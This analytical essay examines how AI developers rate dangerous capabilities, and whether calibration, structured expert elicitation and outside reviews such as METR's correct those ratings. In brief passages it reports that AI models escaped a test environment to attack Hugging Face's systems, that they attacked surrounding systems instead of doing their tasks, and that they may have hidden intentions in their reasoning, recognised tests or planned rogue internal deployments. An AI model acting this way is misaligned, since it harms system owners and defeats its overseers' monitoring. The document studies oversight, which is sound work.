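OpenAI changed its assessment of Astra within a month. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level. Staff had reached that conclusion the night before, after a few days of tests and expert assessment. On September 1, OpenAI rated the model Critical.

By then, OpenAI had direct evidence of what Astra could do. Astra had scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, but staff worried that it might have seen the answers during training, so they built a new test from 20 serious, more recently published flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it also escaped from a hardened browser and gained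 full control of a hardened operating system.

OpenAI tightened security and paused some work on Astra while it was still unsure, and its suspicion proved correct. These precautions would have been just as reasonable if later tests had cleared the model. One confirmed suspicion doesn't show how often OpenAI's suspicions are right, but the company did keep its doubt separate from its conclusion. If it had already rated Astra Critical on August 7, the rating would have stayed the same, and readers could not have seen from it that the evidence had become much stronger.

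OpenAI expects the safeguards to sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including defensive security and long tasks unrelated to hacking.

A higher capability rating doesn't always mean worse behaviour. OpenAI created a test based on the July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to see whether a model would attack surrounding systems instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to attack them in 56 per cent of tests, and Astra in none. Astra may be better behaved or better at recognising a test.

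The attack raises the question of whether OpenAI had rated earlier models too low. Several of its models escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw and reached Hugging Face's internal systems. Astra, the first model OpenAI has rated Critical, wasn't involved, so the models responsible had a lower rating or none.

One unknown flaw doesn't show that a model can find and exploit such flaws across many hardened systems. But a model also qualifies as Critical if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target from only a high-level goal. Whether the models met that condition depends on how well protected Hugging Face was, how novel the attack was, and whether any one of the models could have carried it out alone. A rating below Critical is defensible, though a stricter rater could reasonably have called it too low.

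## Can numbers, calibration and structured expert judgement correct the ratings?

When OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, its staff could have meant a 2 per cent chance or a 90 per cent chance. If they wrote down a probability each time, the company could eventually compare the estimates with later test results.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If someone is well calibrated, about 80 per cent of the things they call 80 per cent likely do happen. The Brier score summarises a person's record in one number, the mean squared gap between probability and outcome:

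(1/N) × Σ(p − o)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

Suppose four employees predict which of 100 tests a new model will pass. The model passes 40 of the 50 easier tests and 10 of the 50 harder ones.

| Forecaster | Forecast for easier tests (80% passed) | Forecast for harder tests (20% passed) | Average forecast | Brier score |
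|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.250 |
| Ben | 80% | 20% | 50% | 0.160 |
| Carla | 95% | 5% | 50% | 0.183 |
| Dev | 65% | 5% | 35% | 0.183 |

Ana is perfectly calibrated because the model passed half the tests, but her forecasts don't separate easy tests from hard ones. Ben is also calibrated, and his forecasts do separate them. Carla is overconfident in both directions, while Dev's forecasts are always 15 points too low. Carla and Dev have the same Brier score because squaring the gaps removes their direction. Dev's bias is visible only when his average forecast of 35 per cent is compared with the actual pass rate of 50 per cent.

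If the four had only said whether a pass was more likely than not, Ben, Carla and Dev would have given the same answer. Because they gave numbers, the company can add 15 points to Dev's next forecasts, though this helps only as long as his error stays the same.

### Weighting experts by their record

A simple average gives Dev as much influence as Ben. The classical model, which the risk analyst Roger Cooke and his colleagues introduced in the late 1980s, gives more weight to experts who have done well on questions with known answers.

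Analysts ask each expert two kinds of question. Target questions are the ones the analysts need answered. *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019), for example, used target questions about how much food prices would change. Seed questions cover related matters, and only the analysts know the answers. For each question, an expert typically gives a low, a middle and a high value, with a 5, 50 and 95 per cent chance that the truth is below them, which creates four bands. If an expert is well calibrated, about 1, 9, 9 and 1 of the true answers to 20 seed questions should fall in the four bands.

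The analysts measure how far the actual pattern is from this one with

D = 2N × Σ s ln(s/e)

where N is the number of seed questions, s is the share of true answers in a band and e is the expected share. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a D at least this large by bad luck.

| Expert | True answers in each band | D | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|
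| Perfect pattern | 1, 9, 9, 1 | 0 | 1 |
| First expert | 2, 8, 9, 1 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| Second expert | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 20.4 | 0.0001 |

The second expert is badly overconfident, because half of the true answers fell outside ranges that should have contained 90 per cent of them. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) describes a second score, informativeness, which is higher for narrower ranges. An expert's weight depends on the product of the two scores. Even if the second expert's ranges were twice as informative as the first's, the first expert would get about 3,000 times as much weight. *Aggregating predictions from experts* (2019) notes that experts below a chosen cutoff get no weight.

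The best-known result favouring the method is weaker than it looks. Cooke and his colleague Goossens compared the method with equal weighting in 45 studies, and it scored higher in 44. But *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that they judged the results using the method's own formula and the same seed questions that had set the weights. An expert who did well on those questions partly by luck would look just as good in the comparison.

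A fairer test uses some of the seed questions to set the weights and the rest to score the panel. Colson and Cooke did this in 2017 with 33 newer studies. Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 26 of them on a measure that combines calibration and informativeness, but equal weights did better on calibration alone. The advantage therefore came from narrower ranges, which are useful for planning but less useful for deciding whether a danger is small enough to accept.

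Critics also doubt that a few seed questions can identify good judges. Bolger and Rowe argued that ten are too few, and that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements. This is a strong objection to drawing fine distinctions between experts, but it matters less for excluding people like the second expert, whose overconfidence was obvious after 20 questions.

*Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applied Cooke's weights to groups of language models. The weights gave the best overall balance of accuracy, calibration and robustness, though they weren't the best on every measure. Their advantage was clearest when a group included unreliable models.

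### Discussion between two private estimates

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is meant to improve the estimates themselves. It is a version of the Delphi method, in which experts make separate estimates, learn what the others answered and why, and then revise.

In the first step, each expert studies the same material and privately gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies in that range. SaferAI's *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses these four answers to reduce overconfidence. Analysts can then stretch every range to the same confidence level. Suppose an expert is 60 per cent confident that a probability is between 20 and 50 per cent, with a best guess of 30 per cent. A 90 per cent range would extend one and a half times as far on each side of the best guess, from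 15 to 60 per cent.

The experts then discuss their answers to clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence, but they don't have to agree. Afterwards each expert makes a second private estimate, and the analysts combine these second estimates mathematically.

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research that found this kind of discussion makes answers more accurate. That finding doesn't show whether IDEA predicts new outcomes better than Cooke's model. Analysts can also combine the two by adding seed questions to IDEA and weighting the second estimates.

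### From a hacking test to the chance of an attack

Murray and his co-authors used IDEA in a SaferAI pilot to turn test results into a probability. They asked cybersecurity experts about one step in a criminal group's attack on a large company, the creation and deployment of malware. Professional forecasters had put the chance of success without AI at 25 per cent. The experts looked at five exercises from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking tasks, and for each one estimated the chance of success if it were the hardest the group's AI model could solve.

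SaferAI invited 20 experts. Seven completed the two-hour workshop, and the researchers excluded two for misunderstanding the question. The table shows the final answers of the five who gave a published estimate for every task.

| Time the fastest human team needed | Group A (3 experts) | Group B (2 experts) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 25.5% |
| 42 minutes | 35–45% | 27–28% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 32–45% | 30% |
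| 4 hours 4 minutes | 55–60% | 33% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 70–75% | 38% |

For the hardest task, the five answers average 58 per cent, but no expert's answer was within 10 points of that. Group A thought that many criminals have limited skills, so a model that could solve such tasks would help them greatly. Group B thought that real malware work is messier than isolated exercises and that few criminals know how to use a model well. Quoting only the average would have been false precision, but the separate numbers showed what the experts disagreed about. They might not have noticed the disagreement if both groups had called the help "meaningful".

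The spread is also hard to interpret because the experts had only 15 minutes per task. Some said that seeing the tasks in order of difficulty inclined them to raise their estimate each time.

The pilot covered one step. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of complete attacks, from amateur phishing to espionage by states. Each model calculates

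yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The chance of success is itself a product. For an attack with steps 1 to k, it is

P(1) × P(2 given 1) × … × P(k given k − 1)

so one very difficult step can keep the whole attack unlikely. Experts estimate how each factor changes when attackers have a model that can solve a given task from Cybench or BountyBench, a test based on real software flaws. A computer then picks one expert at a time, draws random values from that expert's ranges and multiplies them. Thousands of repetitions produce a range for the yearly harm in dollars.

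SaferAI approached 43 experts for this larger study, and nine took part. They covered only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware attacks on small businesses, because even that required about 50 estimates from each person. For the other eight, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 make the estimates in five different expert roles, and one human expert checked them for implausible values.

The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Some also made basic errors. One gave a value three times lower than the baseline without AI, and another gave the same answer for every level of capability. A good judge whose answers are far from everyone else's should usually give a wider range. The correlation between distance from the other experts' answers and width of range varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across the experts, so some barely adjusted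 their ranges.

In the scenario that both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human ones on average, but some of their quantities were up to 70 per cent lower. These estimates are multiplied together, so if the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage were all 70 per cent lower, the total would be about 37 times smaller. The humans' actual estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the simulated experts'. Splitting a risk into factors therefore doesn't remove a bias that affects all of them, and may greatly enlarge it.

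In the risk models, the best AI systems of late 2025 increased the risk in seven of the nine scenarios. It fell in the other two, partly because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which excluded the most harmful possibilities. Murray and his co-authors advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. The models leave out improved defences and assume that attackers have full access to the AI, so they can't yet show how much a developer's safeguards reduce the risk.

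*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a workshop with 22 experts, identifies another weakness in most current risk models. They treat their factors as independent, although an AI model that is good at one step of an attack is probably good at others. Ten factors have 45 possible pairs, so estimating every connection would take far more work than estimating the factors. Jackson and a separate group have proposed using a network of causes to estimate the probability that a threat crosses a set risk threshold. This would give developers a more direct answer, but it needs even more estimates from experts.

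### Repairs that need no risk model

Developers could also print a numerical range beside each label, a simpler change that fits within a normal release schedule. The climate experiments showed that this reduces misreading, and it also lets developers score the ratings against outcomes. If "unlikely" means less than 20 per cent, and 8 of 20 "unlikely" events happen, staff have been using the word for events that are too probable.

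For severity, written descriptions can serve some of the same purpose as numbers. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study of 272 experts, participants spread their probability over levels of harm from negligible to catastrophic, each with a description of the physical, financial or other damage it involves. An expert who thinks a risk is probably minor but has a 2 per cent chance of being catastrophic can record both beliefs, whereas a single label would leave one out.

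Having raters also score a reference model would show whether their standards have shifted. If the staff surveyed about Mythos Preview had also rated Opus 4.6, lower ratings than in the first survey would have suggested that staff had raised their standards. Models from the 2025 laboratory trial with novices could serve a similar purpose in biology, because researchers measured how much those models helped the novices. Raters may still anchor on the reference model, but a measured result is a better anchor than an earlier opinion.

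Recording experts' private estimates before a discussion, as well as their final ones, takes almost no extra work and preserves evidence of disagreement that the final estimates can hide. For the second-hardest task in SaferAI's pilot, the three experts in Group A began at 40, 55 and 60 per cent and ended at 55, 60 and 60. The final estimates nearly agree, but one expert had started far lower. That expert may have learned something or simply given way, and a reader who saw only the second round wouldn't know that the estimate had changed.

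Fixing thresholds and analyses in advance limits staff's freedom to choose a convenient result. Suppose a model is right at a threshold, and there are five defensible ways to analyse its test results, each with an independent 50 per cent chance of putting it below. Staff who choose an analysis after seeing the results have a 97 per cent chance of finding at least one that puts the model below the threshold, compared with 50 per cent for staff who chose one beforehand. Real analyses of the same data usually agree more often than this, so the gap would be smaller.

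Staff can set a threshold early and still get it wrong. A useful plan for Opus 4.6 would also have specified what to do if Anthropic's research tests could no longer rule anything out. It would have included the staff survey questions and the answer that would trigger stronger safeguards. The plan could easily have included the lower answer option that METR requested.

### Teaching an automated judge what experts think

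*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) proposes training automated judges to reproduce expert consensus, because expert panels are slow. Most of its authors work at Forum AI, which develops such judges.

They first interview senior specialists about real AI answers and write their reasoning into explicit standards. Other experts apply the standards to a set of answers, and a senior expert settles disagreements. Engineers then adjust the judge until it agrees with the experts about as well as they agree with each other, or until it stops improving. They may not change the standards to suit the judge. They also lock a core set of test questions before each evaluation, so nobody can replace questions after seeing how a model did.

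Goldfarb and colleagues tested the method on news reporting. Two experts agreed at 0.83 and 0.69 on two measures of source quality, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. The judge scored 0.81 and 0.97 against the experts' consensus, but on a different scale, which combines the share of its positive labels that are right with the share of true positives it finds. Judges without this training did substantially worse.

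These results show that a model can learn to copy expert judgement on one subject, but the researchers calibrated the judge against people's opinions, whereas forecasters are calibrated against actual outcomes. If the experts share a bias, a judge that copies them well will repeat it across thousands of ratings. A judge that had learned from the forecasters who overestimated AI's help to novices would have made the same mistake more consistently. For danger ratings, developers could include some cases with known outcomes, such as transcripts from the 2025 laboratory trial, and check whether the judge correctly identifies the participants who succeeded.

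### Can anyone be calibrated about catastrophes?

The main objection to all these methods is that the events that matter most almost never happen, so a precise estimate of their probability is no easier to check than a rating of "very low". Suppose one expert puts the yearly risk of an AI catastrophe at 1 in 100 and another puts it at 1 in 10,000. The first estimate implies a 90 per cent chance of ten years without a catastrophe, and the second implies a 99.9 per cent chance. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore do little to show which estimate is better. Both experts would also have nearly perfect Brier scores, although their estimates differ by a factor of 100.

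Lorenz and Fritz (2026) argue in *Scalable Delphi* that researchers can still test the people or models that produce such estimates. A reliable judge should accurately predict similar quantities that can be checked, and should change an estimate in the right direction when given relevant evidence. Failing either test is a reason to reject the judge, but passing both is only partial evidence that the judge is reliable.

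The researchers applied these tests to panels of language models with different expert roles. The panels predicted how often AI agents would succeed on three hacking benchmarks, after seeing the results of other agents. With GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.1 as the panellists, the average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points. Guessing the average of the other agents gave errors of 12 to 20 points. When the researchers hid the names of the agents and benchmarks, the predictions became close to useless, so the panels had been using relevant information.

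The same approach could work for a developer's staff. Before each round of tests, they could predict the model's scores, the result of an uplift trial, or whether outsiders will find a serious jailbreak within three months. This would produce dozens of checkable forecasts for every model, and the developer could find someone like Dev within a year. It would also be faster than a full Delphi study, which typically takes three to four months, longer than the gap of less than two months between Anthropic's releases of Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2.

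Good forecasts of test scores don't guarantee good forecasts of danger, though. Lorenz and Fritz's panels also gave ranges of plausible values, which contained the true result in only 39 to 80 per cent of cases. On one benchmark, the panels' largest error was for an agent that outperformed all the others they had seen, which is the situation developers face when they rate a new frontier model.

Experts' errors run in different directions when they predict a model's test scores and when they predict how much it helps novices, so seed questions have to resemble the target question closely. They also have to differ enough from each other, because correlated errors reduce the information they provide. If the errors on 20 questions about the same model have a correlation of 0.3, the questions provide only about as much information as three independent ones. *Calibration scoring under dependent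 seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) proposes a correction for this correlation.

The reply is strongest for the early links in a chain of events, where researchers can score predictions about what a model can do and, with expensive trials, how much it helps people. They have much less evidence for checking estimates of how many people will attempt a biological attack or how much harm one would cause. Jackson and colleagues add that experts struggle to give informed estimates without earlier data. Jackson and colleagues also expect attacks without AI to become harder to find, which would remove the baseline for measuring uplift. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) lists the use and limits of expert elicitation for rare, severe AI risks among the subjects that need more research.

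An expert who can't choose between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 can give the whole range, and a decision-maker can then judge whether the upper end is acceptable. Murray and colleagues similarly argue for publishing even rough estimates, because other experts can then identify the particular number they dispute.

Scoring also can't detect a bias that appears only when something is at stake. An employee has little reason to distort a forecast of next week's test score, but may skew an estimate that could delay a release, as German banks did with estimates that affected their capital requirements. Even an excellent record on seed questions wouldn't reveal this bias. To detect it, someone with no stake in the release would have to make the same estimate from the same evidence.

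## Does outside review correct the ratings?

A developer's main reason to prefer a low rating is that a high one could delay its release. An outside reviewer doesn't have that reason, but the developer usually decides what the reviewer can see and still assigns the rating itself. "Review" also refers to four different jobs, which expose different errors.

| Reviewer | What the reviewer can catch | What the reviewer can miss |
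|---|---|---|
| Internal team told to find faults | Confirmation bias and overconfidence | Self-interest, and assumptions that the whole company shares |
| Outside reader of the developer's argument | Gaps in reasoning, vague wording, leading survey questions | Evidence that the developer left out |
| Outside tester of the model | Abilities that the developer's own tests failed to bring out | Risks that depend on who uses the model and how well the safeguards work |
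| Auditor of whether the company kept to its framework | Skipped steps and missing safeguards | Thresholds that are themselves vague or too high |

Anthropic's missing biological filters show why it matters what reviewers are asked to do. Nobody could have discovered the gap by reading the February risk report, which didn't consider the contractors' platforms. Someone who tested the model through the ordinary service would have found working filters. An auditor who compared the promised safeguards with the company's actual traffic would have had a much better chance of finding the gap.

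Outside testers help most when they don't repeat what staff have already done. Suppose staff miss a dangerous ability 30 per cent of the time and outsiders miss it 40 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, both miss it only 12 per cent of the time. If the outsiders use the same tools and fail wherever staff fail, both miss it 30 per cent of the time.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) warns that outside testers often get limited access, information and time. Like other failures of elicitation, these limits tend to make ratings too low. Outdated methods can also make ratings too low. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) notes that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots, which can hide what a model achieves over hours of work with tools.

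Extra testing can also cause over-rating. If two teams' scores are equally noisy and neither team systematically misses anything, the higher of the two scores will be too high on average, by a little over half a standard deviation. A developer that always acts on the worst result should expect some false alarms.

### What changed after METR's reviews?

The longest record comes from METR's reviews of Anthropic's sabotage risk reports, in which METR mainly acted as an outside reader. *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covers Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) covers Opus 4.6. Both times, Anthropic revised its report after seeing METR's objections, and METR then reviewed the new text. METR graded the objections as minor, significant or critical, as it later did for the staff survey.

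| Review | Significant issues before and after revision | Minor issues before and after revision |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 6, then 3 | 17, then 9 |
| March 2026 | 8, then 6 | 15, then 9 |

METR raised no critical issue in either final review and agreed both times that the risk was very low. In March, Anthropic gave the same rating before and after the revision. The issue counts are only a rough guide to how much the reports improved, because issues with the same grade can differ in importance and a few of the October issues were new.

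METR's most useful discovery in October concerned the reasoning a model writes before it answers, which Anthropic's staff read for signs of bad intentions. If training rewards reasoning that looks harmless, a model may learn to hide such signs. Anthropic first told METR that this training pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that it might not have been, and revised parts of the report, though the rating stayed at "very low".

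METR also asked to interview Anthropic employees who hadn't seen the company's answers. Anthropic agreed and called for volunteers, but METR had completed only one interview by the time it published. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, but a single interview provides only weak reassurance. If one in ten of the relevant employees knew of a problem and would mention it, one interview would have a 10 per cent chance of revealing it, compared with 88 per cent for 20 interviews.

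In March, METR kept its two main objections after Anthropic revised the report. It thought that Opus 4.6 might have behaved well in alignment tests because it recognised them as tests, and that Anthropic had little evidence for an upper limit on the model's abilities, since the company relied mainly on the survey of 16 employees. METR was also still "uncertain" about one of the report's four main claims, that the model was very unlikely to be capable of hiding misaligned goals. Of the eight objections that METR dropped, seven concerned Anthropic's reasoning, which the company could improve by rewriting.

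At least one mistake probably made Opus 4.6 look more dangerous than it was. Anthropic reported that the model was much stronger than earlier models on SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention. The company later told METR privately that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model's real performance was probably lower. METR became slightly less worried about this ability, but slightly more worried that other experiments contained undetected mistakes.

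Readers can't correct a summary without seeing the material it is based on. METR initially overlooked the missing answer in the staff survey and wrote in March that all five people who had given high answers had changed them. It learned of the missing answer only through correspondence for its May review.

The reviews didn't make the labels clearer either. In October, METR called the same risk "low" in its executive summary and "very low" in the body of the review.

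These reviews improved Anthropic's arguments, but it is harder to tell whether they tested the ratings. The ratings may have survived review because they were right, but METR's confidence in March and its conclusion in May both rested partly on the model's uneventful public use since its release.

### A dispute over the August report

Anthropic released its August 2026 risk report without having requested an outside review of it. In version 3 of its policy, the company promises only to "work towards a practice of" seeking comprehensive public reviews, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

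METR published two reviews in the autumn. The first was Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They describe it as relatively lightweight because they had access only to Anthropic's internal version of the report.

The second was METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5. METR wrote it as part of its 11-week investigation of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, so it could also draw on extensive internal data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". Mowshowitz quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who read her colleagues' findings and went further, saying she thought the threshold for "dramatic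 acceleration" appeared to have been crossed already.

METR had criticised the evidence behind earlier ratings, but this time it doubted the capability rating itself, though it accepted the risk rating. These positions are compatible because a model should reach an early-warning threshold before it becomes seriously dangerous.

METR may have disagreed this time because it had better access. But the models had also improved, so the same reviewers might have disagreed even with the limited access they had in May. To separate the two explanations, a company could give one team its full internal data and another team only the written report, and ask both to rate the same model.

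It isn't clear whether METR's review changed Anthropic's view. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish responded that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and promised that the company would publish its own analysis of where it stood against its policy. Anthropic made differing statements about the threshold in the Mythos 5.2 system card and the prospectus, both within a week of METR's review. METR's findings may have contributed to the second.

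### Who controls what the public learns?

For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR made its own assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI instead of starting from a company's argument. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and confidential information about how staff used and monitored those models. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved which confidential facts it could publish. The assessment covered a fixed month and wasn't tied to any model release.

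METR divided its judgement into means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had all three for starting a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that they lacked the means to make one highly robust. Readers who disagree can say which part of the judgement is wrong. But "plausibly", like "very low", has no numerical definition.

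The terms of METR's work have varied widely.

| Review | What METR could use | What the company could do |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot report, October 2025 | Unredacted report, written answers, one staff interview | Check the text for confidential information; made no changes |
| Opus 4.6 sabotage report, March 2026 | Unredacted report, answers to more than two dozen questions | Veto publication; METR made one minor issue less revealing |
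| Automated research, May 2026 | Survey questions, summaries of the follow-ups, some monitoring results | Veto publication; made no redactions |
| Four companies, early 2026 | Internal models and confidential information | Withdraw silently and redact its own information; no right to approve the public report |
| August misalignment section, October 2026 | Internal version of the report | Veto publication; made no redactions |
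| Research acceleration, November 2026 | Internal data for 11 weeks, staff interviews | Redact confidential information; removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

An unused veto can still affect a review, because reviewers who want to publish may soften a criticism before anyone asks them to. There is no direct evidence that this happened. For the reviews in March and May, Anthropic let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so outsiders would probably have noticed if either review had never been published.

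The four-company project had no such protection. Any company could have left without METR telling the public, so readers can't know whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. If three of the ten companies in an assessment had serious problems and two of those three left, even a fully accurate report would show problems at only one company in eight, or 12.5 per cent, when the true share was 30 per cent.

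Redactions are another problem. In November, METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, and it listed important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the missing details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. That is a serious reason to withhold them, since publishing them could increase the risk under review. But outsiders then have to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's, and they can't examine either. A second reviewer with the same confidential access could check METR's conclusions without publishing anything sensitive.

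### Do companies act on what outsiders find?

A reviewer's findings can be correct and still have no effect. In the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026), Stephen Casper and three co-authors examined 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations. The reports, dated March 2023 to August 2026, contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.

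The researchers classified 211 of these as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might indicate a credible hazard under developers' own frameworks. Of the 211, 179 met the researchers' criteria for significant risk. They then looked for a specific and proportionate response, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. A response counted only if the company had documented it publicly and explicitly linked it to the finding.

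The researchers found no such response for 154 of the 179 findings (86 per cent). They documented some use in policy by governments and other policymakers for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

The 86 per cent figure may include findings that companies acted on, because a company that quietly fixed a flaw, or announced a fix without crediting the outsiders, would count as not having responded. If companies had privately dealt with half of the 154 cases, the share without any response would be 43 per cent. The study also measures safeguards rather than ratings. A company can fix a flaw and correctly leave its rating unchanged, or raise a rating and change nothing else.

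If a company fixes problems silently, outsiders can't learn whether its earlier rating was too low. Casper and his co-authors compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They recommend formal arrangements for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up. A duty to reply in writing would be one of the less burdensome arrangements. For example, Anthropic would have had to say, before it ran the next staff survey, whether it accepted METR's criticism of the 50 per cent answer option.

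### When the company chooses its reviewer

Reviewers have interests of their own. The strongest evidence of this is an experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013). Industrial plants there had to hire an outside auditor to measure their emissions, and they chose and paid the auditor themselves.

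The researchers randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. One group kept the usual system. In the other, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Technical staff also repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, but the repeat measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Many of the false readings were just below the legal limit. The new system cut the share of readings that falsely showed compliance by about 80 per cent, and the plants audited under it then reduced their pollution. Because the researchers introduced several changes together, they couldn't say how much of the improvement came from random assignment, central payment or repeat measurements.

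Credit rating agencies have a similar conflict of interest, because the companies that issue bonds pay to have them rated. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) studies how ratings changed when agencies switched from charging investors to charging issuers. Moody's switched in 1970 and Standard & Poor's in 1974. Between those years, Moody's gave the same bonds higher ratings on average than Standard & Poor's did. After Standard & Poor's switched, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

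A reviewer's concern for its reputation can limit this bias. Covitz and Harrison (2003) studied the timing of bond downgrades and found little sign that rating agencies favoured the issuers who mattered most to their business, and concluded that the agencies cared mainly about their reputation. This concern probably restrains bond raters more than it would restrain reviewers of catastrophic AI risk, because bonds default often enough to reveal a careless agency.

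METR relies on donations and doesn't accept payment for its assessments, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, so it avoids the most obvious conflict of interest. But AI companies give it access and tokens (units of model use), which it also uses for its own research and engineering. A company that disliked a review could offer less access next time.

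METR is unusually open about this pressure. In the four-company report, it said that its need for good relationships had influenced some smaller decisions as well as the design, including the option to leave silently. It set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR stands by its conclusions. Leaving out weak claims is normal editing, and it creates bias only if reviewers apply a lower standard to favourable claims.

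Reviewers can also be biased toward overstating risk. An organisation that exists because people worry about AI may attract more attention and donations with an alarming result. METR's reviews show little sign of this, since it repeatedly agreed with Anthropic's low risk ratings and was surprised by how much AI had accelerated the company's research. But an organisation that reviews the same few companies for years could come to either overstate or understate risk.

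Copying the Gujarat system would mean drawing reviewers at random from an approved pool, paying them from a common fund and having a second team repeat some of the tests. Few organisations can currently do this work, so a random draw might often pick the same one. Repeat tests would also check only part of a rating, because nobody can measure the true risk of a catastrophe the way a technician can remeasure a chimney's emissions within days.

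### Making a rating easier to check

Outside reviewers can do some checking without special access if the developer reports its tests in enough detail. STREAM is a standard for how model reports describe tests of chemical and biological abilities. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied the standard to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed that developers published that spring.

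Each report included useful details that the other two lacked. The reports' weakest areas included examples of the test questions and a full account of the conditions under which the developer tested the model. A biologist needs the questions to judge whether they resemble dangerous work, and another tester needs the conditions to tell whether a low score reflects the model's ability or poor elicitation.

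A standard like this can reveal a bad argument for a rating, but a complete report can still support the wrong rating. Readers also need to know what result would have reversed the developer's decision, as with the biology exercise for Mythos 5.2.

Some checks require confidential evidence, however good the public report is. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that outsiders lack reliable ways to judge whether leading developers' safety claims are accurate, and that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains. It proposes several levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit to continuous checks that would work even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), whose members are frontier developers, describes a more modest role for outside assessments, saying they can "confirm or build confidence in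 safety claims" where appropriate and add independent methods. Reviewers who see their job as confirming a claim may look less hard for evidence against it.

### What must developers do now?

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks companies that sign it to use independent outside evaluators for models that pose systemic risks. It allows exceptions, such as when a model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or when the company has searched and can't find a qualified evaluator. Signing is voluntary, although the AI Act behind the code is binding. Charnock and colleagues point out that the code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in practice. A developer could meet the requirement by letting an evaluator briefly test the model through its ordinary service, unless regulators interpret "appropriate" more strictly.

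Mandatory audits begin in Illinois in 2028. Their effect on ratings will depend on what auditors have to check. If auditors only compare a company's conduct with its own framework, they could catch a skipped test or a missing filter but would have to accept a threshold such as "significantly help" as written. A company could also make its audits easier to pass by promising less in its framework.

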